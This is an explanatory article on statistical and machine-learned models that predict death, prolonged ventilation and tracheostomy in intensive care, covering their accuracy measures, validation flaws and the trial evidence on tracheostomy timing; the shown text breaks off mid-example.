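# Machine-learned predictions of death and prolonged ventilation in intensive care: clinician over-reliance and how it is evaluated

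## What are these predictions, and which decisions are they meant to guide?

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats people whose organs are failing. A central treatment is mechanical ventilation, in which a machine pushes air into the lungs through a tube. Most patients need the ventilator for days, but a minority need it for weeks, and many of those die within a year. Statistical models, and more recently machine-learned ones, use a patient's record to estimate how long they will need the ventilator, whether they will have a breathing tube placed through the neck, and whether they will die within 90 days or a year. Developers intend these estimates to help clinicians and families with decisions they have to make anyway, often on poor information.

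### Fourteen days on a ventilator

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 72-year-old woman has severe pneumonia. On her first day in intensive care, doctors sedate her, pass a tube through her mouth into her windpipe (intubation) and connect her to a ventilator. Within 24 hours, her record contains the blood pressures, blood gases and laboratory results needed to calculate a severity score. Her doctors treat the pneumonia and wait, and no decision depends on the score yet.

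Once she needs less oxygen, staff begin weaning her off the ventilator. They usually test whether she is ready with a spontaneous breathing trial, in which they turn the support down or off and watch whether she copes. The review *Ventilator Weaning in Prolonged Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) gives the standard classes: weaning is simple if the patient passes the first trial, difficult if it takes up to three trials within seven days, and prolonged if it takes more trials or more time.

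If she keeps failing, the team will discuss a tracheostomy between about day 7 and day 10. This is a breathing tube placed through an opening in the neck to replace the one in the mouth. *Early Versus Late Tracheostomy* (Mostberger, Glisic and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 to 25% of ICU patients have one. A tracheostomy is more comfortable than a mouth tube, does less damage to the larynx, and lets some patients speak and eat. It can also cause bleeding, infection, narrowing of the windpipe and, occasionally, death. A patient who would have come off the ventilator on day 11 without one gains little from it.

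For decades doctors waited 14 days before performing a tracheostomy, a rule that Mostberger and colleagues trace to the complication rates of the 1960s and 1970s. In 1989, experts advised keeping the breathing tube in the mouth if the patient would need up to 10 days of ventilation, performing a tracheostomy if the need would exceed 21 days, and reassessing daily in between. Doctors need a forecast to follow that advice, since nobody knows on day 7 which patients will need 21 days. The wait has since shortened, and more than half of tracheostomies now take place before day 10 to 14.

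By day 14, the woman's doctors and family have three options. They can leave the tube in her mouth and keep trying to wean her. They can choose a tracheostomy (a neck operation to place a breathing tube) and continued ventilation, perhaps for months and in another facility. Or they can agree on a treatment limitation, a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and move to comfort care, in which the team stops the ventilator, treats breathlessness and pain, and expects her to die. The options overlap, because weaning continues after a tracheostomy and a family can change its mind later. Still, the question of whether to continue life support at all often first comes up when the team asks for consent to a tracheostomy.

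### Who decides, and what surrogates hear

A sedated patient cannot consent, so a surrogate usually makes the decision, most often a spouse, parent or adult child. The professional ideal is shared decision-making, in which the surrogate and clinicians decide together, based on the best evidence and what the patient would have wanted.

Practice in at least one large American hospital fell well short of that. In *Expectations and Outcomes of Prolonged Mechanical Ventilation*, Cox, Martinu and colleagues (2009) followed 126 patients at Duke University Medical Center. They defined prolonged ventilation as at least 4 days with a tracheostomy or at least 21 days without one, and interviewed each patient's surrogate and physician around the time of the tracheostomy. Only 26% of surrogates reported that a physician had discussed the patient's likely survival, general health and need for care. About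 31% believed the physicians, not they, had made the decision. When surrogates explained why they agreed to the tracheostomy, 45% said they wanted to speed weaning or make the patient more comfortable, 28% thought the physician wanted it, and 5% did not know there was an alternative.

These accounts rely on the memory of surrogates under great strain, who may forget conversations that did take place. Since 72% were satisfied with the communication, a unit that relied on satisfaction surveys would have found few problems.

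### From a patient record to a probability

A risk model has three parts: inputs from the patient's record, a function, and a probability that comes out of it. In logistic regression, the standard method behind most bedside scores, the function first adds up the inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

It then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

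Here x₁ might be age and x₂ might be 1 for a patient on dialysis and 0 for anyone else. A total of z = 0.4 gives a probability of about 0.60. Statisticians choose the weights so that the probabilities fit the recorded outcomes of past patients. The result describes how people with similar records fared, but it does not show what caused their deaths or how a different treatment would have changed their outcomes.

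*Clinical review* (Vincent and Moreno, 2010) surveys the oldest models in common use, which score the severity of illness on the first ICU day. APACHE II (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) scores the worst value of each of 12 physiological measurements in the first 24 hours and adds points for age and chronic illness, up to a maximum of 71. The total is combined with the admission diagnosis to give a probability of death in hospital. SAPS II (Simplified Acute Physiology Score) has 17 inputs, and its successor SAPS 3 has 20, with the physiological ones taken within an hour of admission. SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 each day. It was designed mainly to describe the severity of organ failure, not to predict death, although higher totals are associated with more deaths. An international group updated it as SOFA-2 in 2025.

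None of these suits the woman on day 7. Vincent and Moreno write that the outcome scores indicate the risk of death for groups and "were not designed for individual prognostication". The scores predict death before leaving hospital, whereas her family wants to know about next year. They also rely on data from her first day. George, Moseley and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning to predict long-term mortality in patients*, note that many families prefer to try treatment for several days before they discuss its goals, by which time a first-day prediction may no longer hold.

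The ProVent score has a narrower purpose and uses far fewer inputs. On day 21 of ventilation, the patient gets one point for each of the following: being 50 or older, receiving a drug to support blood pressure, having a platelet count of 150,000 or less, and being on dialysis. Johnson (2018), in *PCN Prognosis Assessment Prolonged Mechanical Ventilation (ProVent score)*, lists the share of patients who died within a year at each total: 15% at zero points, 42% at one, and 88% at two. Anyone can add up the points at the bedside, but the steps are coarse. A platelet count just below the cutoff instead of just above it can move a patient from the 42% group to the 88% group. A later version, ProVent 14, uses data from day 14. According to a trial registration, *Prognostic Estimates Among ICU Clinicians* (2024), it is unclear how often clinicians use it.

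Machine-learned models use much more of the patient's record. The neural network that George and colleagues built for patients on at least 7 days of ventilation has 250 inputs, including several of the older severity scores as well as vital signs, laboratory values, diagnoses and medication from admission, day 1 and day 7. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of weighted sums, so the effect of one input can depend on the value of another. A plain logistic regression allows this only if a statistician adds the combination to the model. The last layer applies the same squeezing function as above to give a single probability, here of death within three months. An algorithm sets the weights by trial and correction on past cases. The network has too many weights for a clinician to trace how it reached a result, which is possible with ProVent's four points.

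### Reading a model's accuracy

A cut-off turns a probability into a yes or no by counting every patient above it as a predicted death. George and colleagues tested their network on 867 ICU stays that were not used to set its weights. In 360 of these, the patient died within three months. The counts below are calculated from their published rates and are accurate to within rounding.

| | Dead at three months | Alive at three months |
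|---|---|---|
| **Prediction: death** | 210 | 120 |
| **Prediction: survival** | 150 | 387 |

Sensitivity is the share of deaths that the model flagged, 210 of 360, or 58%. Specificity is the share of survivors it left unflagged, 387 of 507, or 76%. A family asks instead how likely a given prediction is to be right. For a prediction of death, this is the positive predictive value, which was 64%, because 210 of the 330 patients flagged for death died and the other 120 were alive three months later. For a prediction of survival, it is the negative predictive value, which was 72%, or 387 of 537.

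Predictive values also depend on the share of patients who die. If 20% of a unit's patients died instead of 42%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 38%, so most predictions of death would be wrong. Lowering the cut-off identifies more of the patients who die but also flags more of those who survive.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, meaning how well a model ranks patients by risk, across all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who lived. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The network scored 0.74. First-day scores often have higher AUROCs. Vincent and Moreno cite 0.892 for APACHE IV in Californian hospitals, and *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ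 Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.79 for death in the ICU. But those figures cover all admissions, including people who were plainly going to recover within days. By day 7 of ventilation, many of the patients whose outcomes were easy to predict have left the unit or died, and those who remain are harder to tell apart.

A model used to guide a conversation about one patient must be well calibrated as well as able to rank patients by risk. Calibration means, for example, that about 70% of patients given a 70% risk of death die.

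A well-calibrated prediction of death is useful even for a single patient. A doctor who stopped treatment for every patient with a predicted mortality of 10% would end many more lives that could have continued than one who did so at 90%, so each family has reason to care which kind of doctor it has. Beil, Proft and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care*, go too far when they argue that, because a patient will either live or die, there is "no objective difference" between the two predictions for an individual. But they are right to warn that a number taken from a group can give a family false hope or false despair.

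### The case for giving a prognosis

The argument for these models starts with poor patient outcomes. George and colleagues write that 60 to 70% of older adults who receive a tracheostomy die within 12 months, and fewer than 10% regain functional independence. For those who will not survive, the operation may do little except prolong dying, with weeks or months of distressing symptoms. Many people would not choose this, and the review *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a survey in which most seriously ill patients would decline treatment if they were to survive with severe functional or cognitive impairment.

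Families tend to expect better outcomes than patients have. In the Duke cohort, 93% of surrogates expected the patient to be alive in a year and 71% expected no major functional limitation. A year later, 56% of patients were alive and 9% were alive and independent. Of the survivors, 61% still needed daily help from a family member or friend, and most of those helpers had quit a job or changed their working hours to provide it.

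The physicians were more accurate, and they did not always err towards optimism. About 44% of them expected survival, which was lower than the share of patients who survived, although George and colleagues cite other work in which clinicians overestimated survival. An extra week of observation does not seem to help much either. *Outcome Predictions at Two Time Points among Surrogates and Physicians* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.69 for physicians' first predictions of survival and 0.66 for surrogates', and later revisions were no more accurate. The network's 0.74 comes from other patients and is well within the margin of error around the physicians' figure, so it does not prove that the model would outperform them.

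A more accurate prediction would close only part of the gap between doctors' and families' expectations. *Shared Decision-Making Communication and Prognostic Misunderstanding in the ICU* (Vick, Berger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed physicians and patients' surrogates before and after 137 family meetings about patients on at least 10 days of ventilation. After the meeting, the median surrogate put the patient's chance of surviving a year at about 90%, and the median physician put it at 60%. When surrogates were asked to guess the physician's estimate, their median guess was 70%, and 42% of them were off by 20 points or more. So part of the gap was misunderstanding. Much of the rest looks like disagreement, since surrogates had a fair idea of what the physician thought but were more hopeful, perhaps because of faith or because they knew the patient. Clinicians also misjudge families. *Are We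 on the Same Page?* (You, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians who underestimated a family's expectations were more often dealing with a spouse or partner, and with relatives high in hope and optimism.

Outcomes also vary widely around these poor averages. *Long-term outcome and health-related quality of life in difficult-to-wean patients* describes a centre that selected patients with a stable underlying illness and little damage outside the lungs. Of those discharged from the ICU still dependent on a ventilator, 73% were alive at one year and 40% at five. Giving their families the average for all older tracheostomy patients would badly mislead them, which is the best argument for individual predictions. It is less clear whether existing models can provide these. The review *Algorithmic prognostication in critical care* (2021) concluded that severity scores, after decades of use,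 had not been shown to improve outcomes for individual patients, and that machine-learned tools were still untested in trials. In *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026) still find that most ICU models are based on past records from single hospitals and that few have been evaluated prospectively.

Measuring accuracy on past records tests only the first step of a longer process. A model takes the woman's data up to day 7 and produces a probability, perhaps a 60% risk of death within 90 days. Someone has set a threshold probability, the risk above which they would act. A clinician weighs the model's estimate against what the bedside shows and talks to her husband. She then receives a tracheostomy, more time or comfort care, and she lives or dies. A sound probability can still lead to harm if the clinician gives it more weight than it deserves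 for this patient, or if the team withdraws the ventilator because of it and her death is then recorded as a correct prediction.

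## How well can models predict prolonged ventilation and tracheostomy?

Models rank patients by their risk of prolonged ventilation or tracheostomy fairly well in the hospitals that supplied their data, with AUROCs mostly between 0.75 and 0.92. They do much worse at yes-or-no predictions. At their published cut-offs, some models miss more than half of the patients who have these outcomes, and others produce mostly false alarms. Two scores also did markedly worse when researchers tested them on patients in another country. Better algorithms would solve only part of the problem, because both outcomes are poor proxies for what doctors want to know, such as whether a patient on day 7 will still need the ventilator two weeks later.

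### From old records to a forecast

Developers first decide how long ventilation must last to count as prolonged. Wong, Cheung and colleagues (2020) reviewed such models in *Machine Learning Methods to Predict Acute Respiratory Failure* and found cut-offs from 48 hours to 7 days. In *Prolonged mechanical ventilation and its associated factors among adult patients*, Dayama, Abate and colleagues (2026) required at least six hours of ventilation a day for 21 consecutive days. The cut-off should depend on the decision the model is meant to support. In *The LoVe score*, Hilders, Lijović and colleagues (2026) chose 48 hours because their Length of Ventilation score is for choices that staff make just after intubation, such as how to humidify the air. A 48-hour cut-off is too short to help staff decide whether to perform a tracheostomy on day 7.

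Next, developers fix the moment of prediction, since the model may use nothing recorded after it. Hilders and colleagues used measurements from four hours before intubation to one hour after, and placed the prediction at the end of that window. *Predicting Tracheostomy Need on Admission to the Intensive Care Unit* (Nguyen, Amanian and colleagues, 2024) was less strict. Despite its title, it used data from the first 24 hours, so its forecast is available a day after admission at the earliest. It also included only patients who stayed more than 48 hours, and doctors do not know at admission which patients those will be.

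An algorithm then fits the model to past cases. Several of the models below use gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients by yes-or-no questions, such as whether their blood is acidic, until each patient falls into a group with a number attached. One small tree predicts poorly, so the algorithm adds up many of them, fitting each to the errors that the earlier ones left:

1. Every patient starts with the same score z, which matches the overall rate. If 16% of patients receive a tracheostomy, z = ln(0.16 / 0.84) = −1.66.
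2. The algorithm converts each score into a probability p with the same squeezing function as in logistic regression. It subtracts p from the outcome y, which is 1 for a tracheostomy and 0 for none. At the start, the error is 0.84 for a patient who received one and −0.16 for a patient who did not.
3. It grows a small tree h that separates patients with positive errors from those with negative errors.
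4. It adds a fraction η of the tree's output to each score, so that new z = old z + η·h(x), and returns to step 2.

If the first tree adds 0.25 to z for patients whose airways needed frequent suctioning, their z rises to −1.41 and their probability rises from 16% to about 20%. Developers then fit the second tree to the remaining errors. Because a later question in a tree can depend on the answer to an earlier one, the sum of the trees captures combinations of inputs, as a neural network does. With too many trees, the model also fits chance patterns in the training data, so developers hold back part of that data to decide when to stop adding trees. A random forest also combines many trees, but it trains each one separately on a random subset of patients and inputs.

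Finally, the developers test the model on patients whose records played no part in fitting it. Vali, Paydar and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction prolonged mechanical ventilation in trauma patients of the intensive care unit*, show how this can go wrong. Only 16% of their 1,138 patients needed at least 14 days of ventilation, so they balanced the groups by adding artificial patients, made by blending the records of similar real ones. They did this before separating the test set, so a test patient could be a blend of people whose records had trained the model. Balancing also meant that half the patients in the test set had the outcome. Their random forest's positive predictive value of 90% for this outcome would be about 65% at the real rate of 16%, even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

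Even a properly separated random test set comes from the same hospitals as the training set, with the same doctors and habits. This design is still common. As recently as July 2026, Shao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Construction and validation of a tracheostomy prediction model*, randomly split 508 stroke patients from one hospital, using 70% for fitting and 30% for testing. Researchers learn more by testing the finished model at another hospital or on new patients as they arrive.

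### What the models found and missed

An early model from 2018 used gradient-boosted trees on data from 20,262 patients in MIMIC, a public database from a single American hospital. Its inputs were severity scores from the first ICU day and chronic illnesses. Wong and colleagues give its AUROC as 0.82 for ventilation beyond 7 days and 0.83 for tracheostomy. The model identified 48% of the patients who needed ventilation for more than 7 days, and 41% of its positive predictions were correct. It identified 27% of the patients who had a tracheostomy, and 32% of those positive predictions were correct. The patients were in hospital between 2001 and 2012, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

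Nguyen and colleagues studied a much broader sample of 38,508 ventilated patients from a database covering 335 American ICUs. Of these patients, 1,605 (4%) received a tracheostomy. Their boosted trees reached an AUROC of 0.794, only slightly better than logistic regression at 0.775. Reducing the inputs from 331 to 20 lowered the trees' AUROC only to 0.778. Pneumonia or sepsis at admission and chronic respiratory failure influenced the predictions most.

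In *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Predict Tracheostomy Requirement*, Birtane, Özdemir and colleagues (2026) waited longer before predicting, using data from the first five days of ventilation. Of their 6,507 patients at one hospital in Istanbul, 1,049 later received a tracheostomy. The best of their ten algorithms, again boosted trees, had an AUROC of 0.92 on the test set, compared with 0.91 for logistic regression. First-day models score lower. Birtane and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.73 for the Japanese score for patients with sepsis in *Development and validation of the STeP score for predicting tracheostomy*.

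The Istanbul model nevertheless missed most of the patients who received a tracheostomy, with a sensitivity of 36%. The test set was a fifth of the data, so it held about 210 of the 1,049 patients who had the operation. The model flagged about 76 of them and missed about 134. Its specificity was 97%, but that is less impressive than it sounds because 84% of patients never had the operation. The model's AUROC could still be high because AUROC covers every possible cut-off, while sensitivity is measured at only one.

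The 0.92 may be too high. Every patient should have spent at least five days (120 hours) on the ventilator, yet a quarter of those without a tracheostomy stayed in the ICU for 47 hours or less. The most influential input was the number of times staff suctioned secretions from the airway during the first five days, with a median of 11 for patients who received a tracheostomy and 1 for the rest. Patients who leave or die after two days have less time to need suctioning. If the analysis included such patients, the count partly measured how long they stayed, and the model would do worse among patients who are still on the ventilator on day 5.

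### Why most alarms can be false

*Multicenter derivation and validation of an early warning score* (Dziadzko, Novotny and colleagues, 2018) describes APPROVE (Accurate Prediction of Prolonged Ventilation), a random forest that estimates whether a patient will die in hospital or need at least 48 hours of ventilation. It is for hospital patients who are not yet on a ventilator, most of them outside the ICU. The team built it on half of 68,775 admissions to four hospitals in 2013 and tested it on the other half. In 2017 they ran it live, every four hours, on 2,258 admissions to a fifth hospital.

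The model's AUROC was 0.87 on the 2013 records and 0.90 on the 2017 patients. (Wong and colleagues give 0.77 to 0.80, but for ventilation of any length.) At the highest of three cut-offs, only 21% of flagged patients in 2013 and 16% in 2017 went on to die or need 48 hours of ventilation. At the lowest cut-off, the model detected 89% of these events in 2017, but only 9% of the patients it flagged had one.

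Because the AUROC compares patients in pairs, it takes no account of how rare the event is, but the positive predictive value (PPV) does:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the event. In 1,000 admissions like those of 2017, about 16 patients would have it, and APPROVE would flag 10 of them at its highest cut-off. It would also flag 49 (5%) of the other 984, so 10 of its 59 alarms would be correct. If 30% of patients had the event, about 85% of alarms would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. The table repeats this calculation for the other models, using their published rates.

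| Per 1,000 patients | Have the outcome | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC model, ventilation over 7 days (Wong and colleagues) | 136 | 65 | 71 | 93 |
| MIMIC model, tracheostomy (Wong and colleagues) | 70 | 19 | 51 | 40 |
| Tracheostomy after day 5 (Birtane and colleagues) | 161 | 58 | 103 | 25 |
| APPROVE in 2017, death or ventilation for 48 hours (Dziadzko and colleagues) | 16 | 10 | 6 | 49 |

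The harm from a false alarm depends on how staff respond to it. An APPROVE alarm prompts a doctor to see a patient sooner, and five unnecessary visits may be acceptable for each useful one, at least until staff begin to ignore the alarms. A false prediction of prolonged ventilation could lead to a tracheostomy in a patient who would have come off the ventilator a few days later.

APPROVE's live test also had only 35 events, too few to show that it was better than two simple bedside warning scores, which had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.77 on the same patients. Doctors on the wards received APPROVE's alerts, which may have changed whom they intubated.

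### A tracheostomy is a decision

Birtane and colleagues, like the others, trained their model to predict whether a patient received a tracheostomy. Hospital records don't show whether the patient needed one, and no laboratory value or scan can establish that. The model therefore estimates what the doctors in its data would do with a similar patient. If those doctors operated too readily, the model will give high probabilities to patients who don't need the operation, and a unit that follows it will also operate too readily. Old records also reflect outdated practices, including the 14-day wait that many doctors have since abandoned.

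A model can appear excellent in the hospital where it was developed and fail in another. In *Limitations of Retrospective Machine Learning Models for Predicting Tracheostomy After Cardiac Surgery*, Wiesmueller, Rösch and colleagues (2026) tested a points score, published by a Chinese team in 2022, on heart-surgery patients in Erlangen, Germany. The score uses risk factors such as age over 60, kidney disease and emergency surgery. The researchers compared all 118 patients who had received a tracheostomy with 118 who had not, and the score's AUROC was 0.57, barely better than guessing.

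The team then trained new models on its own 4,744 patients, using four algorithms and four sets of inputs, and these failed too. The researchers attributed much of the failure to the outcome being predicted, because over the ten years of data, several intensive care doctors with different preferences had made the decisions without a common rule. This is plausible, but the researchers cannot use their data to distinguish it from two other explanations. There were very few tracheostomies to learn from, and the inputs were mostly fixed facts about the patient and the operation, with little about how breathing changed from day to day, which doctors watch when considering a tracheostomy.

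Wiesmueller and colleagues recommend predicting failure to wean instead, with data collected prospectively at several hospitals. Such a prediction would be closer to what a family needs to know on day 7, though doctors also differ in how often they try to take a patient off the ventilator.

### When death looks like a quick recovery

A model that predicts only whether ventilation will last more than 7 days puts a patient who dies after four days on a ventilator in the same group as one who comes off after four days and goes home. Such deaths were common in *Predicting Outcome and Duration of Mechanical Ventilation in Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure* (Villar, González-Martín and colleagues, 2025). The study analysed 996 patients in Spain whose lungs were not supplying enough oxygen and who spent at least two days on a ventilator. Of the 493 whose ventilation ended within 7 days, 184 (37%)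 had died in the ICU.

The same happens with tracheostomy. In the Istanbul data, 2,114 of the 5,458 patients who did not have the operation died in the ICU. Lactate builds up in the blood of very sick patients, and a low level raised the predicted probability of a tracheostomy. Birtane and colleagues suggest that patients with high lactate often die before anyone considers the operation. A low probability from such a model can therefore mean that a patient will soon breathe unaided or will soon die, and a doctor who presents it to the family as good news could be badly wrong.

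Researchers have tried several remedies, and each changes what the model predicts. Hilders and colleagues counted death within 48 hours as prolonged ventilation, so a high score can mean either a long course or an early death. Excluding these patients gave similar accuracy, but clinicians can't do that at the bedside because they don't yet know who will die that early. Villar and colleagues predicted three outcomes: survival, death after 2 to 7 days of ventilation, and death after more than 7 days. Their best model had an AUROC of about 0.86 for distinguishing survivors from each of the two groups who died. However, theyounted as one group the 309 survivors who needed ventilation for at most a week and the 360 who needed it for longer, a distinction that matters for tracheostomy. They acknowledge that the model predicted prolonged ventilation "only modestly".

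### Different cut-offs, different hospitals

Prolonged ventilation can be common or rare, depending on the cut-off used to define it. In *Prolonged Mechanical Ventilation and In-Hospital Mortality Following Open-Heart Surgery*, 155 of 249 patients had prolonged ventilation when the cut-off was 24 hours, and 14 did when it was 96 hours. Diabetes was more common among patients ventilated for more than 24 hours. No characteristic was significantly associated with ventilation for more than 96 hours, but 14 patients are too few to rule out most associations.

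Accuracy also varies with the cut-off. Vali and colleagues modelled the same trauma patients at six cut-offs, and the AUROC of their logistic regression ranged from 0.76 at 3 and 7 days to 0.85 at 23 days. The flaws in their test make the exact values unreliable, but a model with an AUROC of 0.85 for one definition is not necessarily better than one with 0.76 for another. Differences between patient groups make such comparisons even harder.

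The LoVe score is a cleaner test because Hilders and colleagues kept the definition of prolonged ventilation the same and changed the hospital. They built the score on patients in Amsterdam, using heart rate, breathing rate, blood acidity and two ventilator settings, then tested it on more than 32,000 periods of ventilation in a newer version of the MIMIC database. Among patients who had not had heart surgery, the AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.68, and the share of prolonged cases that the score identified fell from 61% to 47%. Among heart-surgery patients, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

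Hilders and colleagues take these results as confirmation that the score generalises. That is generous for a drop of this size, although the score still did better than chance. The two hospitals were very different. Patients without heart surgery spent an average of 120 hours on the ventilator in Amsterdam and 39 hours in the American hospital. Villar and colleagues note that models of ventilation length often perform poorly when researchers validate them, partly because of differences in patients, time frames and definitions.

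According to earlier work cited by Villar and colleagues, doctors also forecast prolonged ventilation inaccurately, so even a modestly accurate model might help. Neither Villar and colleagues nor Hilders and colleagues compared their models with the treating doctors' forecasts for the same patients.

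## Does a prediction show when to perform a tracheostomy?

Even an accurate prediction of prolonged ventilation would not show when to perform a tracheostomy. That decision depends on how operating earlier would affect the patient, and most trials have found no clear effect on survival. The same trials show how often doctors' predictions fail, because doctors had to select patients they expected to need prolonged ventilation.

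### The TracMan trial

*Effect of early vs late tracheostomy placement on survival in patients* (Young, Harrison and colleagues, 2013) reports TracMan, the largest trial of tracheostomy timing. The trial enrolled 909 adults in 72 British intensive care units. Every patient had been on a ventilator for less than four days, and the treating doctor expected at least seven more days of ventilation, based on judgement rather than a validated score. The researchers randomly assigned half of the patients to a tracheostomy within four days of admission. For the other half, doctors waited until at least day 10 and operated only if the patient still seemed to need it.

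The table adds details from Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, and from EBSCO's *Delaying Tracheostomy May Reduce Unnecessary Procedures in Mechanically Ventilated Adults*.

| | Early | Deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Had a tracheostomy | 91.9% | 44.9% |
| Dead at 30 days | 30.8% | 31.5% |
| Dead at two years | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| Had a complication of tracheostomy (share of the whole group) | 5.1% | 3.6% |
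| Days with sedation (median, 30-day survivors) | 5 | 8 |
| Days of breathing support (mean) | 13.6 | 15.2 |

Thirty-day mortality was 0.7 percentage points lower with early tracheostomy. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.4 points in favour of waiting to 6.7 points in favour of operating early. The researchers had planned for 1,692 patients but stopped short of that when funding ran out and enthusiasm waned, so they could easily have missed a benefit of two or three lives saved per 100 patients.

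For every 100 patients, the early policy led to 47 more tracheostomies and about 1.5 more patients with a complication, most often bleeding. The Bottom Line's *TracMan*, another appraisal, notes that the researchers did not study long-term complications, so the true harm is probably larger. But under the early policy, the typical patient who survived 30 days was sedated on five days instead of eight. Staff knew which group each patient was in, which may have influenced how much sedation they gave.

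Less sedation benefits patients who could then be awake and communicating, and some patients would accept an operation for it. But about half of the patients who had an early tracheostomy would not have had one if their doctors had waited.

### Why half of the deferred group never had one

Doctors had overestimated how long many of these patients would need the ventilator, but others avoided a tracheostomy only because they died first. Summaries of TracMan differ on the proportions. The Bottom Line reports that 19.6% of the deferred group recovered before day 10. *Tracheotomie* (Oppert, Jungehülsing and Nibbe, 2024) reports that about two thirds of the deferred patients without a tracheostomy had come off the ventilator, which would be roughly 36% of the whole deferred group.

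A smaller trial by Diaz-Prieto, Mateu and colleagues (2014), *A randomized clinical trial for the timing of tracheotomy*, assigned 489 patients at Bellvitge University Hospital, near Barcelona, to a tracheostomy before day 8 or from day 14 if they still needed it. Before randomizing each patient, the investigators asked whether the treating doctor would accept either assignment. Doctors refused for 58% of the patients because they expected to remove the breathing tube within days. These patients stayed in the analysis, and their doctors decided as usual whether to perform a tracheostomy. The exact counts for the deferred group are below, with the right-hand column calculated by subtraction.

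| Deferred group at Bellvitge | Doctor accepted the draw (104) | Doctor expected to remove the tube soon (140) |
|---|---|---|
| Had a tracheostomy | 76 | 59 |
| Came off the ventilator without one | 13 | 74 |
| Died without one | 15 | 7 |

Of the 28 patients in the left-hand column who did not have a tracheostomy, 15 had died, so the expectation of a long course was clearly wrong for only 13 of 104 patients. Doctors were wrong more often when they were optimistic. Of the 140 patients they expected to take off the ventilator within days, 59 had a tracheostomy. They made these forecasts between day 5 and day 7, later than the doctors in TracMan, and by then some of the quick recoveries had already happened.

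Timing made little difference to survival here too. At 90 days, 25.7% of the early group and 29.9% of the deferred group had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Median sedation was 11 days in the early group and 14 in the deferred group.

### Stroke, trauma and the pooled trials

A score might select patients for tracheostomy better than judgement alone. The SETPOINT2 trial came closest to testing this. It enrolled 382 ventilated patients with severe stroke at 26 American and German centres, as Bösel, Niesen and colleagues report in *Effect of Early vs Standard Approach to Tracheostomy on Functional Outcome* (2022). To be enrolled, patients had to score more than 10 on the SETscore, and the treating specialists had to expect prolonged ventilation and a tracheostomy, according to *Surgical Versus Dilational Tracheostomy in Patients with Severe Stroke* (Schneider, Meis and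 colleagues, 2024). The SETscore adds up points for swallowing problems, coma, the site and size of the brain damage, and trouble in the lungs and other organs.

In the early group, 95.2% of patients had a tracheostomy, at a median of four days after intubation. In the control group, where doctors waited until day 10, 67% had one. The early group therefore had 28 more operations per 100 patients, compared with 47 more in TracMan. The score may partly explain the smaller difference, but many stroke patients cannot protect their own airway, so more of them would need a tracheostomy however doctors selected them. Even with both tests, about 22% of the control group came off the ventilator without the operation, based on Oppert and colleagues' estimate that this happened to two thirds of those who never had one.

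Six months later, 43.5% of the early group and 47.1% of the control group were alive without severe disability. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 14.3 percentage points worse with early tracheostomy to 7.2 points better, so the result does not rule out a worthwhile benefit or a serious harm.

Reviews that pool the trials reach different conclusions. In *Early versus late tracheostomy in critically ill patients*, Boni, Tonietto and colleagues (2025) examined 22 earlier reviews and pooled 19 trials. Patients with early tracheostomy had less ventilator-associated pneumonia (odds ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.89). If 20% of patients would otherwise develop pneumonia, this would lower the share to about 14%. For death, the odds ratio was 0.85 (0.70 to 1.03), which is compatible with no difference. Eight of the 22 reviews had reported lower mortality, on evidence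 that Boni and colleagues rate as weak.

Much of the evidence that early tracheostomy improves survival comes from one trial. In *September 2013 Tucson Critical Care Journal Club* (2013), Hsu and Gerald describe this 2004 trial, in which Rumbak and colleagues halved mortality by operating within two days of intubation instead of on days 14 to 16. They suggest that a long wait with a tube in the mouth now does less harm because ventilators and care have improved. Oppert and colleagues write that a 2015 Cochrane review linked early tracheostomy to lower mortality, but that essentially only the 2004 trial showed this. They also cite a newer analysis estimating that early tracheostomy saves about one life per 100 procedures, an effect that TracMan was far too small to detect.

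Reviewers also differ on whether early tracheostomy shortens ventilation. *Timing of tracheotomy in ICU patients* found no significant difference in duration between early and late operations across eight trials. *Timing of Tracheostomy in ICU Patients*, a later review, found somewhat shorter ventilation after early operations, but the results varied greatly between trials.

There is hardly any trial evidence for people with several life-threatening injuries. Cochrane's *When adults with more than one life-threatening injury need a tracheostomy* (2025) includes only one randomised trial, with 60 patients. In that trial, early tracheostomy made little or no difference to deaths, time in intensive care or lung infections. The trial did not show the lower pneumonia rate that Boni and colleagues found, but it was too small to contradict their finding. The Cochrane reviewers also found signs of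 a shorter stay in intensive care, but only in non-randomised studies.

Some doctors have already become more cautious about tracheostomy. German guidelines do not recommend early tracheostomy, according to Oppert and colleagues. *Tracheostomy practice in a uk dgh* reports that the number of tracheostomies at one British hospital fell from 55 in 2009 to 18 in 2014, and that overall outcomes for patients ventilated for more than five days did not change.

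### Risk is not treatment effect

Suppose that, on day 5 of ventilation, a model estimates that a patient with pneumonia has an 80% risk of still needing the ventilator on day 21. To choose between operating now and waiting, the doctor needs a risk estimate for each option, but the model provides only one.

Call the risk with an early tracheostomy r₁ and the risk with waiting r₀. The treatment effect is the difference between them, r₀ − r₁. A model fitted to old records estimates a blend of the two:

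p = e·r₁ + (1 − e)·r₀

Here e is the share of similar patients whose doctors operated early. The formula assumes that there were no unrecorded differences between these patients and the others. In the invented example below, doctors operated early on a third of patients of each kind.

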